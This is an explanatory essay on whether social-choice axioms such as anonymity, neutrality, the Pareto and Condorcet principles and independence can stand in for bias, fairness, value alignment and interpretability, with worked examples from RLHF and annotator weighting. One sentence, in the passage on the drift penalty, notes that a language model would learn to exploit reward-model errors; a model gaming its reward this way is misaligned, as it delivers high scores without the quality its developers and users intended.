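# Social-choice axioms as formal stand-ins for bias, fairness, value alignment and interpretability in machine learning

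## The five axioms and the machine-learning notions they are said to express

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group whose members want different things can make a single choice, and of the properties of different methods of choosing. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the subject in eighteenth-century France, where they defended rival ways of counting votes, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form around 1950. Machine-learning researchers have recently become interested in it because AI companies train language models on the judgments of many people, who often disagree.

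The public asks that machine-learning systems be unbiased, fair, aligned with human values and interpretable, but these everyday words don't settle whether a given system meets the ideals. Social choice theorists state their own ideals as axioms, exact conditions that a voting method either meets or fails. In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025) suggested that five of these axioms can serve as formal versions of the machine-learning ideals: anonymity for absence of bias, neutrality for fairness, the Pareto and Condorcet principles for value alignment, and independence for interpretability. If they are right, some vague questions about neural networks can be made precise and settled by proof or by counting. Axioms used this way are proxies, formal properties that stand in for normative notions, and an axiom can be exact without capturing the notion it stands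 in for.

### Profiles, voting rules and the axiomatic method

The standard setting has n voters and m alternatives, which may be candidates, policies or the answers a chatbot could give to a question. Each voter ranks all the alternatives from best to worst, without ties. A profile lists each voter's ranking. A voting rule is a function that maps each profile to a set of one or more winners, allowing for ties.

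"Function" has its mathematical sense here. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, an aggregation rule is a mapping from inputs to outputs, not a set of instructions, so two different counting procedures are the same rule if they always produce the same result. A neural network that takes a profile encoded as a string of numbers and outputs the winners therefore implements a voting rule, whatever happens in its layers. For the same reason, an axiom for voting rules constrains only which outputs go with which inputs.

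Five voters can rank three alternatives in 6^5 = 7,776 ways, and a voting rule can assign any of seven sets of winners to each of these profiles. That makes 7^7776 possible rules, a number with more than 6,500 digits, and nearly all of them are absurd. Theorists using the axiomatic method narrow the choice by stating properties that a sensible rule should have and proving which rules have them. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two alternatives, majority rule is the only rule that works on every profile, treats voters alike, treats alternatives alike and responds positively when voters move towards an alternative. With three or more alternatives, there are several plausible ways to extend majority rule, and they can select different winners.

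Three of them recur throughout the literature. Plurality elects the alternative with the most first places. Borda gives an alternative m − 1 points for each voter who ranks it first, m − 2 for each who ranks it second, and so on down to 0 for last, and elects the one with the highest total. Copeland compares the alternatives two at a time and elects the one that wins the most of these majority contests. (Hornischer and Terzopoulou's formula for Copeland also credits a tied contest, while their wording counts only wins. With an odd number of voters no contest can tie, and the two versions agree.)

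A small profile with five voters is enough to separate the rules:

| | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | a | b |
| Middle | b | c |
| Worst | c | a |

Plurality elects a, with three first places against two for b. Copeland also elects a, which beats both b and c by three votes to two. Borda elects b, which gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points, against 3 × 2 = 6 for a and 2 for c. A defender of Borda would reply that two of the five voters put a last and nobody puts b last, while a defender of Condorcet would reply that a majority prefers a. Both claims are true, so the dispute is about what a collective choice should respect.

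### The axioms, for sets of winners

Hornischer and Terzopoulou check an axiom for one rule on one profile at a time. The result is 1 if the rule F satisfies the axiom on the profile P, −1 if F violates it, and 0 if the axiom does not apply to P.

Anonymity applies to every profile. A rule satisfies it on P if F(π(P)) = F(P) for every reshuffling π of the voters, meaning that the winners stay the same when voters exchange their ballots. Suppose someone ran Plurality on the five-voter profile but counted voter 5's ballot three times. Then b would win four to three. If voters 1 and 5 swapped ballots, a would win five to two, so the weighted count violates anonymity.

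Neutrality requires a rule to treat all alternatives alike, just as anonymity requires it to treat all voters alike. Like anonymity, it applies to every profile. A rule satisfies neutrality on a profile P if F(σ(P)) = σ(F(P)) for every renaming σ of the alternatives. If the names a and c are swapped on all five ballots, a neutral rule that elected a must now elect c, and one that elected b must still elect b. A rule that favours a default option is not neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a jury that may convict only by a supermajority, a departure from neutrality that the presumption of innocence can justify.

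An alternative x Pareto-dominates another alternative y if every voter ranks x above y. A rule satisfies the Pareto principle if it never selects a Pareto-dominated alternative as a winner. In the five-voter profile, all five voters rank b above c, so c must lose. The principle does not determine whether a or b should win, because the voters disagree about that pair.

An alternative x is the Condorcet winner if, for every other alternative y, more than half of the voters rank x above y. When a profile P has a Condorcet winner x, a rule F satisfies the Condorcet principle on P if F(P) = {x}, meaning that x is the only winner. Here a is the Condorcet winner, so Plurality and Copeland satisfy the principle on this profile and Borda violates it. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner, and the principle doesn't apply to them. For example, if a third of the voters rank x, y, z, another third y,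 z, x and the rest z, x, y, then two thirds prefer x to y, two thirds y to z and two thirds z to x.

Independence applies to a profile P whenever at least one alternative loses. Let x be a winner and y a loser in P, and let P′ be any other profile in which exactly the same voters, not just the same number, rank x above y. Voters may change the rest of their rankings in any way. The rule satisfies independence on P if, for every such x, y and P′, y still does not win in P′. The axiom allows x to stop winning, but y must not become a winner through changes unrelated to how voters rank x against y.

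Borda violates it. Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 now rank a, c, b, and voters 4 and 5 rank b, a, c. Only c has moved, so every voter still ranks a and b in the same order as before. Yet the totals are now 8 points for a, 4 for b and 3 for c, so a wins, although it lost to b before.

Plurality and Copeland also fail independence on the same five-voter profile, though less obviously. Both elected a, so they fail if b can be made to win without any voter changing how they rank a against b. Suppose only voter 1 changes their ballot, moving c from the bottom to the top. Now a and b have two first places each, so they tie for the win under Plurality. Under Copeland, a beats b by three to two, b beats c by four to one, and c beats a by three to two. Each alternative wins one contest, so all three are elected. Plurality, Borda and Copeland satisfy anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto principle on every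 profile, but none of them satisfies independence on every profile. Arrow's impossibility theorem explains why no one has found a reasonable rule that satisfies all four.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou turn these verdicts into a score by sampling many profiles and computing the satisfaction degree, which is the share of profiles on which the rule satisfies the axiom, among the sampled profiles to which the axiom applies. The score measures how often a rule fails but not how badly. For example, a network that changes its winners under one of fifty reshufflings of the voters gets the same −1 for that profile as a network that changes them under all fifty.

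Arrow worked with rules that rank all the alternatives, so the axioms are worded slightly differently for them. The Pareto principle requires that if everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y, even when neither comes near the top. Independence requires that the collective order of x and y depend only on how the voters order x and y. If all five voters ranked a, b, c, Plurality would elect a and satisfy the Pareto principle for sets of winners. But as a ranking rule it would violate Arrow's version, because it would tie b and c, since neither has any first places, even though everyone prefers b to c.

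### The proposed reading

Hornischer and Terzopoulou developed these scores to study neural networks they had trained to act as voting rules. They write that the axioms "can be seen as mathematical formalizations of important normative notions", and briefly explain each pairing. A network that satisfies anonymity is not biased towards particular individuals. One that satisfies neutrality treats all alternatives equally, which is how they explain fairness. Under the Pareto principle, if all individuals value one alternative more than another, the network aligns with them. Hornischer and Terzopoulou say the Condorcet principle works similarly. Independence provides a sense of "compositionality" because one can understand the network's choice between two alternatives while ignoring all the others.

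The table sets each notion beside its axiom and gives the verdict on the three rules for the five-voter profile.

| Axiom | Notion | Plurality | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Absence of bias | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Neutrality | Fairness | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Pareto principle | Value alignment | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Condorcet principle | Value alignment | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
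| Independence | Interpretability | violated | violated | violated |

The paper formalises one respect in which a network can be unbiased and one in which it can be fair, rather than presenting a theory of bias or of fairness. Its list begins with the words "For example", and it says elsewhere that it does not directly engage with the ethical side of using social choice for alignment. It also does not apply the labels rigidly. When it reviews earlier work on learned voting rules by Mohsin and colleagues, it places variants of anonymity under fairness.

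But they also draw a stronger conclusion. Having trained networks directly to satisfy the axioms, they write that this provides a way of improving a network, in a mathematically precise sense, with regard to bias, fairness, value alignment and interpretability. An axiom can illustrate one of these notions well and still be a poor training target, so the conclusion holds only if, for example, a network that scores higher on independence is also more interpretable.

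### Where language models aggregate preferences

The axioms are relevant to AI beyond counting ballots with neural networks, which few people will ever do. The usual way of training chatbots includes a step that aggregates preferences, whether or not its designers think of it as voting.

The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators see a prompt and two responses to it, and pick the one they prefer. From many such comparisons the developers fit a reward model, a function r that gives each response a numerical score. They then adjust the language model so that it produces responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard way of fitting the scores, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of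 an annotator preferring response y to response y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Two options with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Training fits the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))) over all comparisons.

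The formula is based on the assumption that there is one true scale of quality, which annotators read with some error. Under this assumption, disagreement between annotators is measurement error, and pooling their readings is ordinary statistics. Halpern and colleagues argue that the assumption fails when people differ in what they value. The fit still returns a single number for each response, so it fixes a trade-off between the annotators' values that nobody chose openly.

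Suppose the voters in the five-voter profile are annotators, and a, b and c are three answers to one prompt. Each annotator compares every pair, giving fifteen comparisons. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards put b about 0.31 above a, and a about 1.24 above c. The fitted model therefore predicts that 58% of annotators will prefer b to a, although 60% prefer a to b in the data. Answer b gets the highest reward because every annotator prefers it to c. The rewards rank the answers in the same order as Borda points, and a language model trained on them would learn to favour b. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has the same profile with colours in place of letters, and calls the result counterintuitive. A supporter of Borda would disagree, because the choice between a and b is a choice between voting rules, which is settled here by the training formula.

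In 2024, a dozen researchers from AI and voting theory turned this idea into a research programme.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers who train on human judgments already face questions of social choice, namely whose judgments to collect, in what form, and how to combine them. In their example with 23 voters and three alternatives, the same ballots produce a different winner under each of three rules. Borda puts C first, instant runoff (which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places) puts A first, and ranked pairs puts B first. They propose making the aggregation step explicit, for instance by having a jury rank the responses to each prompt and combining the rankings with a rule chosen for its properties.

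Conitzer and colleagues warn against carrying over every voting concept unexamined. Developers might have reason to give experienced evaluators more weight, which violates anonymity, and the paper leaves open whether democratic norms apply in such a case. The voters may also be principles rather than people, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each with its own ranking of the responses. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) adopts this view, under which the Pareto principle requires that a response that is better by every principle get the higher reward. Some axioms also need rewording to fit reward models. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) restates unanimity and the Condorcet principle, but finds no clear translation for the requirement that a rule produce no ties.

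### Three tests of a proxy

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, and they have methods for checking whether a measure captures what it is meant to. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these methods to machine learning. They distinguish a construct, such as socioeconomic status or fairness, from its operationalisation, the measurable quantity that stands in for it. They argue that many of the harms researchers have found in automated systems come from a mismatch between the two.

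One example is a model that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The programme was for the patients with the greatest care needs, and the model measured need by the cost of care. Cost depends on access to care as well as on health, and Black patients had incurred different costs from white patients with the same needs. The model could therefore predict costs perfectly and still misjudge need. Black and white patients with comparable predicted costs did not have comparable health, and 18% of the patients the model selected were Black.

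Jacobs and Wallach divide the validity of a measure into seven aspects, including whether it captures the whole construct, whether it accidentally picks up other constructs, and what happens when people act on it. They insist that validity is a matter of degree and that critical reasoning has to support it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their framework to language models that judge other models' output. For axioms, which are exact while most social measurements are noisy, the question of validity reduces to three tests.

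- Necessity: does the notion require the axiom? If a system can be fair while violating neutrality, a violation is no proof of unfairness.
- Sufficiency: does the axiom suffice for the notion? If a system can satisfy anonymity and still be biased, a perfect score is no certificate.
- Degree: does a higher score mean more of the notion? If not, training a network to raise its score may leave the notion where it was, or make matters worse.

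An axiom's use depends on which tests it passes. If it is necessary but not sufficient, any violation points to a real fault. If it is sufficient but not necessary, satisfying it shows that a system has the desired property, but a violation does not show that the property is missing. Either kind of axiom can still fail the test of degree, because a satisfaction degree is an average over sampled profiles. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), axioms often constrain a rule only on rare configurations of ballots. A network may therefore score well because the sample contains few of the profiles on which people would care about the result.

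The tests also presuppose that one knows which notion is at stake, and people seldom agree on what fairness means. Jacobs and Wallach call it an essentially contested construct, with several understandings that can conflict. Their example is COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants for their risk of reoffending. Its critics called it unfair because it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker called it fair because a high-risk label meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. When the groups' rates of reoffending differ, no such program can meet both standards. The two sides were defending different values and did not dispute the mathematics. Whether neutrality expresses fairness therefore depends on whose idea of fairness one means.

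## Does anonymity capture absence of bias, and neutrality fairness?

Machine-learning researchers usually call a system biased or unfair for one of three reasons. The training data may represent some people poorly, as when a speech recogniser is trained mostly on young speakers and then transcribes old ones badly. The system's errors or benefits may be distributed unequally across groups. Or the system may treat two people differently although they are alike in every respect that matters to the decision.

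Researchers have several measures of fairness between groups. Statistical parity holds if the same share of each group gets the favourable decision. Equalised odds holds if the error rates are the same in each group. Suppose a bank's program assesses 100 loan applicants from each of two groups and approves exactly those who would repay, 80 in one group and 40 in the other. It makes no errors, so it satisfies equalised odds, but it violates statistical parity because it approves 80% of one group and 40% of the other. Fairness to individuals requires similar applicants to get similar scores, so it needs a measure of how similar two applicants are for the purpose at hand.

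The usual definitions of fairness in machine learning rely on group labels, outcomes such as who would have repaid a loan, or a measure of similarity between people. A profile of rankings contains none of these. The usual definitions also concern the people a system makes decisions about, whereas anonymity concerns the people who supply the judgments, and neutrality concerns the options. The two axioms can therefore capture only the part of bias and fairness that depends on how a rule treats its inputs.

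### Equal weight without equal influence

Under an anonymous rule, the outcome depends only on how many voters submit each ranking. Five voters ranking three alternatives can form 7,776 profiles but only 252 different tallies, and profiles with the same tally must have the same winners. Anonymity therefore excludes dictatorship, extra votes for landowners and every other privilege based on a voter's identity.

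The guarantee matters for neural networks because training may leave a network more sensitive to ballots at the beginning of its input than to those at the end. If an election office lists the ballots by district, such a network gives more weight to the districts at the top of the list, though nobody intended it.

Counting everyone equally can still leave some people with no influence. Suppose 100 voters settle ten yes-or-no questions by majority, and the same 51 voters always oppose the same 49. Majority rule is anonymous and neutral, yet the 51 win all ten questions and the 49 never affect the result. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat this as a question of group fairness. Social choice theorists mostly study group fairness as proportionality, which requires that a group making up x% of the stakeholders be able to influence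 at least x% of the decisions. By that standard, the minority should have settled about five of the ten questions.

Averaging many people's preferences into one reward can have a similar effect. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that standard RLHF systematically aligns models less well with groups that hold minority preferences, although the paper's data came from a controlled setting that may not resemble production. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes an axiom meant to address this problem, group preference matching, which requires a model to reproduce each group's preferences in proportion to the group's share of the population.

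Anonymity is compatible with such remedies. If a randomly drawn ballot decided each of the ten questions, the minority would win 4.9 of them on average, and the procedure would still treat all voters alike. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. But majority rule and the lottery both satisfy anonymity, so the axiom gives no reason to prefer either.

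Bachmann and colleagues point out that a system can also satisfy anonymity by ignoring everyone. For example, a rule that declares all alternatives winners on every profile is useless, but it fully satisfies both anonymity and neutrality. Reshuffling the voters doesn't change the result, and renaming the alternatives leaves the full set the same.

A higher satisfaction degree for anonymity also does not reliably mean less bias. Consider 55 voters choosing between two alternatives by majority, with voter 1's ballot counted twice. The extra vote matters only if the totals are 28 to 27. If each voter is equally likely to choose either alternative, this happens on 21% of profiles, so the rule's satisfaction degree is 79%. If each voter instead has a 60% chance of favouring the first alternative, close results are rarer and the satisfaction degree rises to 93%, even though voter 1's ballot still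 counts twice.

### Fairness between groups of voters

*Learning to Design Fair and Private Voting Rules* (Mohsin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applies statistical parity, a fairness criterion from machine learning, to voting in response to the problem of permanent majorities. It divides the voters into two groups and compares how much each group gets from the winner. In its example, the larger group has 80 voters and the smaller has 20, and an alternative is worth 2 to a voter who ranks it first, 1 if ranked second and 0 if ranked last.

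| Group | Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | 30 | A, B, C |
| Larger | 30 | B, A, C |
| Larger | 20 | A, C, B |
| Smaller | 10 | B, C, A |
| Smaller | 10 | C, B, A |

Alternative A has the highest average utility, 1.3 against 1.2 for B and 0.5 for C, and both Plurality and Borda elect it. But the larger group gets 1.625 on average from A, and the smaller group gets nothing. From B they get 1.125 and 1.5. Mohsin and colleagues define the imbalance of an alternative as the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the average for all voters:

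imbalance = |average for group 1 − average for group 2| / average for everyone

The imbalance is 1.25 for A, 0.31 for B and 2.5 for C, so B is the fairest choice here. If the groups' averages are nearly equal, the imbalance is close to zero and statistical parity approximately holds.

This kind of fairness conflicts with anonymity, although Hornischer and Terzopoulou class it as a variant of anonymity. Suppose the 20 voters in the smaller group exchange ballots with the 20 members of the larger group who ranked A, C, B. The pile of ballots is the same, but now the smaller group gets 2 from A and nothing from B. The imbalance of A falls to 0.67 and that of B rises to 1.25, so A is the fairest choice. An anonymous rule must give the same result in both cases, so it cannot always choose the fairest alternative by this measure. A rule that does so must take into account who belongs to which group.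 It can treat members of the same group as interchangeable, which is a weaker kind of anonymity, but not members of different groups.

Mohsin and colleagues score a whole rule by the profile on which its winner has the greatest imbalance. With groups of 80 and 20, the imbalance can reach 5 if the winner gives the smaller group everything and the larger group nothing, and 1.25 in the reverse case. They rescale this worst-case imbalance into a fairness score whose lowest possible value is 0. They prove that for every Condorcet rule and every positional scoring rule (a rule that, like Plurality or Borda, gives fixed points for each rank), there are group sizes and utilities for which the fairness is 0.

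Whether a result is fair depends largely on voters' utilities, which rankings do not reveal. Suppose half of the larger group ranks A, C, B and the other half B, C, A, while everyone in the smaller group puts C first. Borda and Copeland elect C. If voters care only about getting their first choice, this is the worst possible result, because the smaller group of 20 gets everything and the larger group of 80 gets nothing. If a second choice is worth half as much as a first, C gives every voter at least half the utility of their first choice, and many people would call it a good compromise. The theorem thus proves that no standard rule is fair under all assumptions about utility, but not that standard rules are usually unfair.

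Making results more equal lowers average utility. Mohsin and colleagues propose a family of rules that choose the least imbalanced alternative among those with at least a set percentage of the highest average utility. At 100%, the rule is Borda, and at 0%, only fairness counts. In the first example, B has 92% of A's average utility, so a rule with a 90% threshold elects B, which reduces average utility by 8% and imbalance by three quarters.

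They also trained a machine-learning model to make the compromise, generating 2.4 million random profiles for each setting. Where the Condorcet winner and the fairest alternative differed, they flipped a weighted coin to decide which one the model should learn to choose. With groups of 100 and 40, the learned rules were fairer than Copeland and elected the Condorcet winner almost as often. The learned rules also mostly beat the threshold rules on that comparison, but the threshold rules did better when the aim was average utility. All these tests used artificial voters.

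Rules of this kind need personal data about each voter's group. To protect this data, Mohsin and colleagues let each voter, with some probability, submit a random ballot instead of the true one. In a shorter version of the paper, *Learning to Design Fair and Private Voting Rules (Extended Abstract)*, they report that moderate privacy reduces both average utility and fairness by roughly 5 to 15%.

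### Who votes, and how often

Anonymity applies to whichever voters a rule receives. If the public is evenly split on a question but 80% of the annotators a company hires are on one side, an anonymous count gives that side an 80% majority. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that an RLHF reward model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors does not represent society's preferences. Conitzer and colleagues write that, as of 2024, developers had found their evaluators through crowdwork sites such as Mechanical Turk, freelance platforms such as Upwork and data-labelling firms such as Scale AI. They suggest that developers borrow from the methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, or let the people affected elect representatives.

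Survey statisticians use a simpler correction, giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. Here each annotator on the overrepresented side would have a weight of 0.625 and each on the other side a weight of 2.5, which restores the even split. This correction violates anonymity among the annotators to treat members of the public equally.

Annotators also differ in how many judgments they give. In an election every ballot is the same size, but in RLHF each annotator compares only some of the responses, and *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* notes that there is no guarantee about which annotators judge which responses. The Bradley–Terry loss adds one term for each comparison, regardless of who made it. If two annotators swap their complete lists of comparisons, the loss and the fitted rewards stay the same, so the method is anonymous. But an annotator who makes 100 comparisons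 contributes 100 times as many terms to the loss as an annotator who makes one.

Suppose one annotator makes 100 comparisons between a short and a detailed answer and always picks the short one, while 60 others make one such comparison each and pick the detailed one. If the reward depends only on the style of the answer, the fitted model predicts that people prefer short answers 62.5% of the time, even though 60 of the 61 annotators prefer detailed ones. If the developers gave each annotator the same total weight, the model would predict that people prefer detailed answers 98% of the time. Both methods are anonymous, but the first trains a chatbot to give short answers and the second trains it to give detailed ones.

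*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that RLHF on pooled labels affects each person's expected welfare exactly as a lottery over annotators would. For each question, the lottery draws an annotator with a probability equal to that person's share of the labels and follows that annotator's choice. The result assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of a response, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training data contains. In the example above, the busy annotator would settle 62.5% of the questions. Wojtowicz and colleagues call such training anonymous because it discards names, but whoever assembles the pool of annotators still decides how much power each of them has.

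They also estimated the preferences of 2,387 people in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices between language-model responses, and calculated how each would fare under different methods. Under RLHF, some would be worse off than if the model picked between the responses at random. Weighting everyone equally did not solve this, since some people would also be worse off under a lottery with equal chances and under a model that maximised total welfare.

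As a remedy, Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximising total welfare on condition that nobody falls below a chosen floor. Mathematically, this gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. If the floor is the same for everyone, the extra weight depends on what people want and not on who they are, so the method can remain anonymous. The floor lowers average welfare, mainly because meeting a few people's preferences makes everyone else worse off. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set it.

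### Neutrality between people and between responses

Equal treatment of all alternatives sounds like fairness to persons, but it can be that only if the alternatives are persons.

Suppose a committee of five ranks ten job applicants, five men and five women with matching qualifications, and a rule picks the winner from the rankings. A neutral rule can't favour any applicant by name, so it can't break ties alphabetically or give the director's nephew a bonus. But if three of the five members rank every man above every woman, each man beats each woman by at least three votes to two, and Copeland's rule selects a man. If the committee fills twenty posts this way, it hires twenty men, which is the largest possible violation of statistical parity even though Copeland's rule is neutral.

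The same goes for less familiar prejudices. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues that Hornischer and Terzopoulou cite, language models acted as voters, and the order of the alternatives seemed to affect their votes. If all the voters favour whatever comes first on the list, a neutral rule counts that preference like any other.

Correcting for a known prejudice can require violating neutrality. Suppose the committee learns from a blind re-marking that its members deduct two points from applicants who attended a certain college, and decides to add the two points back. Applicant a attended that college and has 8 points, while b did not and has 9. After the correction, a wins by 10 to 9. If the names a and b are swapped on all the ballots, a has 9 points and b has 8, so a wins again, by 11 to 8 after the correction. A neutral rule would have to elect b after the swap. The correction violates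 neutrality because it depends on where a went to college, which is not in the ballots but is the reason the correction is fair.

In most proposals for AI alignment, the alternatives are responses to a prompt, policies or, as Conitzer and colleagues suggest, probability distributions over responses, rather than people. Neutrality then means that the voting rule favours no alternative before the votes are counted. It treats an insulting answer the same as a polite one, and a policy that harms a minority the same as one that doesn't. How this impartiality between options affects people depends entirely on the voters.

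A reward model must also violate neutrality to be useful, because it has to score responses that no annotator has seen, and it can do so only from their content. For example, a very simple reward model might score answers in proportion to their length, with a factor that training can make positive or negative. If all annotators prefer the long answer to the medium one and the medium one to the short one, the model learns to rank the long answer first. Swapping "long" and "medium" on every ballot makes the medium answer everyone's favorite, but the model can't rank it first, because its score is always highest for either the longest or the shortest answer. This violation comes from a limit on what the model can learn and isn't a form of unfairness.

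### Deliberate departures

Designers often have good reasons to violate the axioms, one being that some voters know more than others. Suppose one expert is right about a factual question 90% of the time and two laypeople are each right 60% of the time, all independently. A majority vote among the three is right 79% of the time, so the group would do better to follow the expert. In general, the most accurate way to combine independent judgments is to weight each voter by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is that voter's chance of being right. The expert then outweighs five laypeople but not six. This argument works only for questions that have a right answer, so it gives no reason to count an expert's tastes or values for more.

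Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity is a sensible requirement for AI systems at all, because a system may affect some stakeholders far more than others, and those people may deserve more consideration. Unequal weights are easy to abuse, however. Bachmann and colleagues want a democratic procedure, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, to set the weights.

Whether such schemes violate anonymity depends on what counts as part of the ballot. If a ballot consists of a ranking and a record of past accuracy, two voters who exchange ballots also exchange their records, so a rule that weights voters by accuracy is anonymous. But a rule that gives landowners two votes also becomes anonymous if the ballot states whether the voter owns land. The axiom therefore excludes unjust privileges only after someone has decided which facts about a voter may matter, and disputes about bias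 are mostly about that decision.

Neutrality also has justified exceptions. Suppose reviewers vote on whether a chatbot should answer a risky medical question, and the developers think a harmful answer is twice as bad as an unnecessary refusal. The chatbot should then answer only if the chance that the answer is safe exceeds two thirds. If the developers estimate that chance by the share of reviewers who vote to answer, the chatbot should refuse whether six or four out of ten do so. A neutral rule would have to answer in one of these cases.

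RLHF has a default of this kind built in. The penalty for drifting away from the starting model favours responses that the model already tends to produce. In the standard version, where the starting model gives a response y with probability p₀(y), the ideal result of training gives it with a probability proportional to

p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose only two responses are possible, and the starting model gives the first 90% of the time and the second 10%. If their rewards are equal, training leaves these shares as they were. If β is 1 and the second response has a reward higher by 1, its share rises to only 23%. If the first response has the higher reward by the same margin, its share rises to 96%. Equally strong support thus leads to very different results, depending on which response was common to begin with.

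The penalty is useful because reward models make errors, especially on text unlike their training data, and the language model would otherwise learn to exploit them. But the starting model's habits come from its earlier training, mostly on internet text, and if that text over-represents one side of a political dispute, the penalty helps preserve the imbalance. A neutrality test would show the same violation whether the default kept the model coherent or partisan.

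### The case for the two proxies

Both axioms are easy to test, which is an advantage over most measures of fairness. An auditor reshuffles the ballots or renames the alternatives, runs the system again and compares the winners. No one has to collect data on race or sex, find out who would have repaid a loan or agree on what a good outcome is. With five alternatives there are only 120 renamings, so the auditor can try them all. With 55 voters there are about 10^73 reshufflings, so the auditor has to take a sample, but a single failure proves a violation and gives the developers a concrete example.

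The axioms are also plausible minimum conditions when the voters have equal stakes and equal knowledge, they judge the same alternatives, and no alternative has a claim to be the default. When a club votes on where to hold its annual dinner, for example, there is no good reason to count one member's ballot twice or give one restaurant a bonus. Even then, a rule that must name a single winner can't always satisfy both axioms. If two voters disagree about two alternatives, the rule has to favour either a voter or an alternative.

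In less symmetric situations, a violation is a reason to ask the designers for a justification. Developers who give doctors extra weight on medical questions can offer one, and others can dispute it. But networks trained to imitate anonymous rules often give one voter more weight than another because of where their ballots appear in the input, which no one can justify in this way.

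## Do the Pareto and Condorcet principles capture value alignment?

A rule that declares every alternative a winner, whatever the voters prefer, satisfies anonymity and neutrality. The Pareto and Condorcet principles exclude this rule because both tie the result to the voters' preferences, which makes them natural candidates for a formal version of value alignment.

Most decisions about a chatbot's behaviour favour some people over others. But if every annotator prefers response A to response B, a model that favours B pleases none of them. Halpern and colleagues regard unanimity as the strongest sign of consensus annotators can give. They add that every standard voting rule respects it, but reward models trained on comparisons can violate it.

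The Condorcet principle extends the Pareto principle from unanimous preferences to majority preferences. If a Condorcet winner loses, more than half of the voters preferred it to the alternative that won. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* describes a Condorcet winner as a consensus choice and argues that an alignment method best reflects the population's interests if it always selects that winner.

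In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used the Pareto principle to derive a general theory of collective choice. He assumed that each person's preferences between risky prospects obey the axioms of expected utility, so that a utility function Uᵢ represents them, and that the collective preferences obey the same axioms. If the collective also prefers x to y whenever everyone does, its utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

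U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, identify this theorem as the usual technical argument for aligning AI with people's aggregate preferences. But the theorem doesn't specify how much weight each person's preferences should get. A system that serves two people respects their unanimous preferences whether it gives each a weight of 0.5 or gives one 0.99 and the other 0.01.

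### How rarely voters are unanimous

If n voters rank the alternatives at random, each is equally likely to put x above y or y above x. All n agree on the pair, in either direction, with probability 2 × 2^−n = 2^(1−n), which is 1 in 512 for ten voters. Five alternatives form ten pairs, so the expected number of unanimous pairs is 10/512, or about 0.02. With 55 voters, the expected number is below 10^−15.

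With ten voters, a rule that picks one of the five alternatives uniformly at random, regardless of the ballots, elects a Pareto-dominated alternative on fewer than 0.4% of random profiles. A tester could look only at profiles where all voters rank some pair of alternatives the same way, but a sample of 10,000 random profiles would include fewer than 200 of these on average.

People's rankings agree more often than random ones would, especially when one response is plainly bad, but unanimity becomes rare as groups grow. If each voter independently has a 95% chance of preferring x to y, ten voters are unanimous about 60% of the time and a hundred voters less than 1% of the time. The Pareto principle applies only when preferences are unanimous, so it permits either choice when 999 people prefer x and one prefers y.

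The Pareto principle also permits dictatorship. A rule that always elects voter 1's favourite never elects a Pareto-dominated alternative, because voter 1 prefers nothing else to the winner. A company could train a chatbot to please only its chief executive and still satisfy the principle on every profile, provided the executive was one of the voters. The principle is therefore far from sufficient for alignment with a group, and its value depends on whether it is necessary.

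### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler gave a well-known counterexample in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004). Two men want to fight a duel, each confident of winning. Suppose winning is worth 1 to each man, losing is worth −5 and calling off the duel is worth 0. If each puts his own chance of winning at 90%, each expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from fighting, so they unanimously prefer to fight. But only one of them can win, so the total value to the two men is 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, and someone who cared about both would stop the duel.

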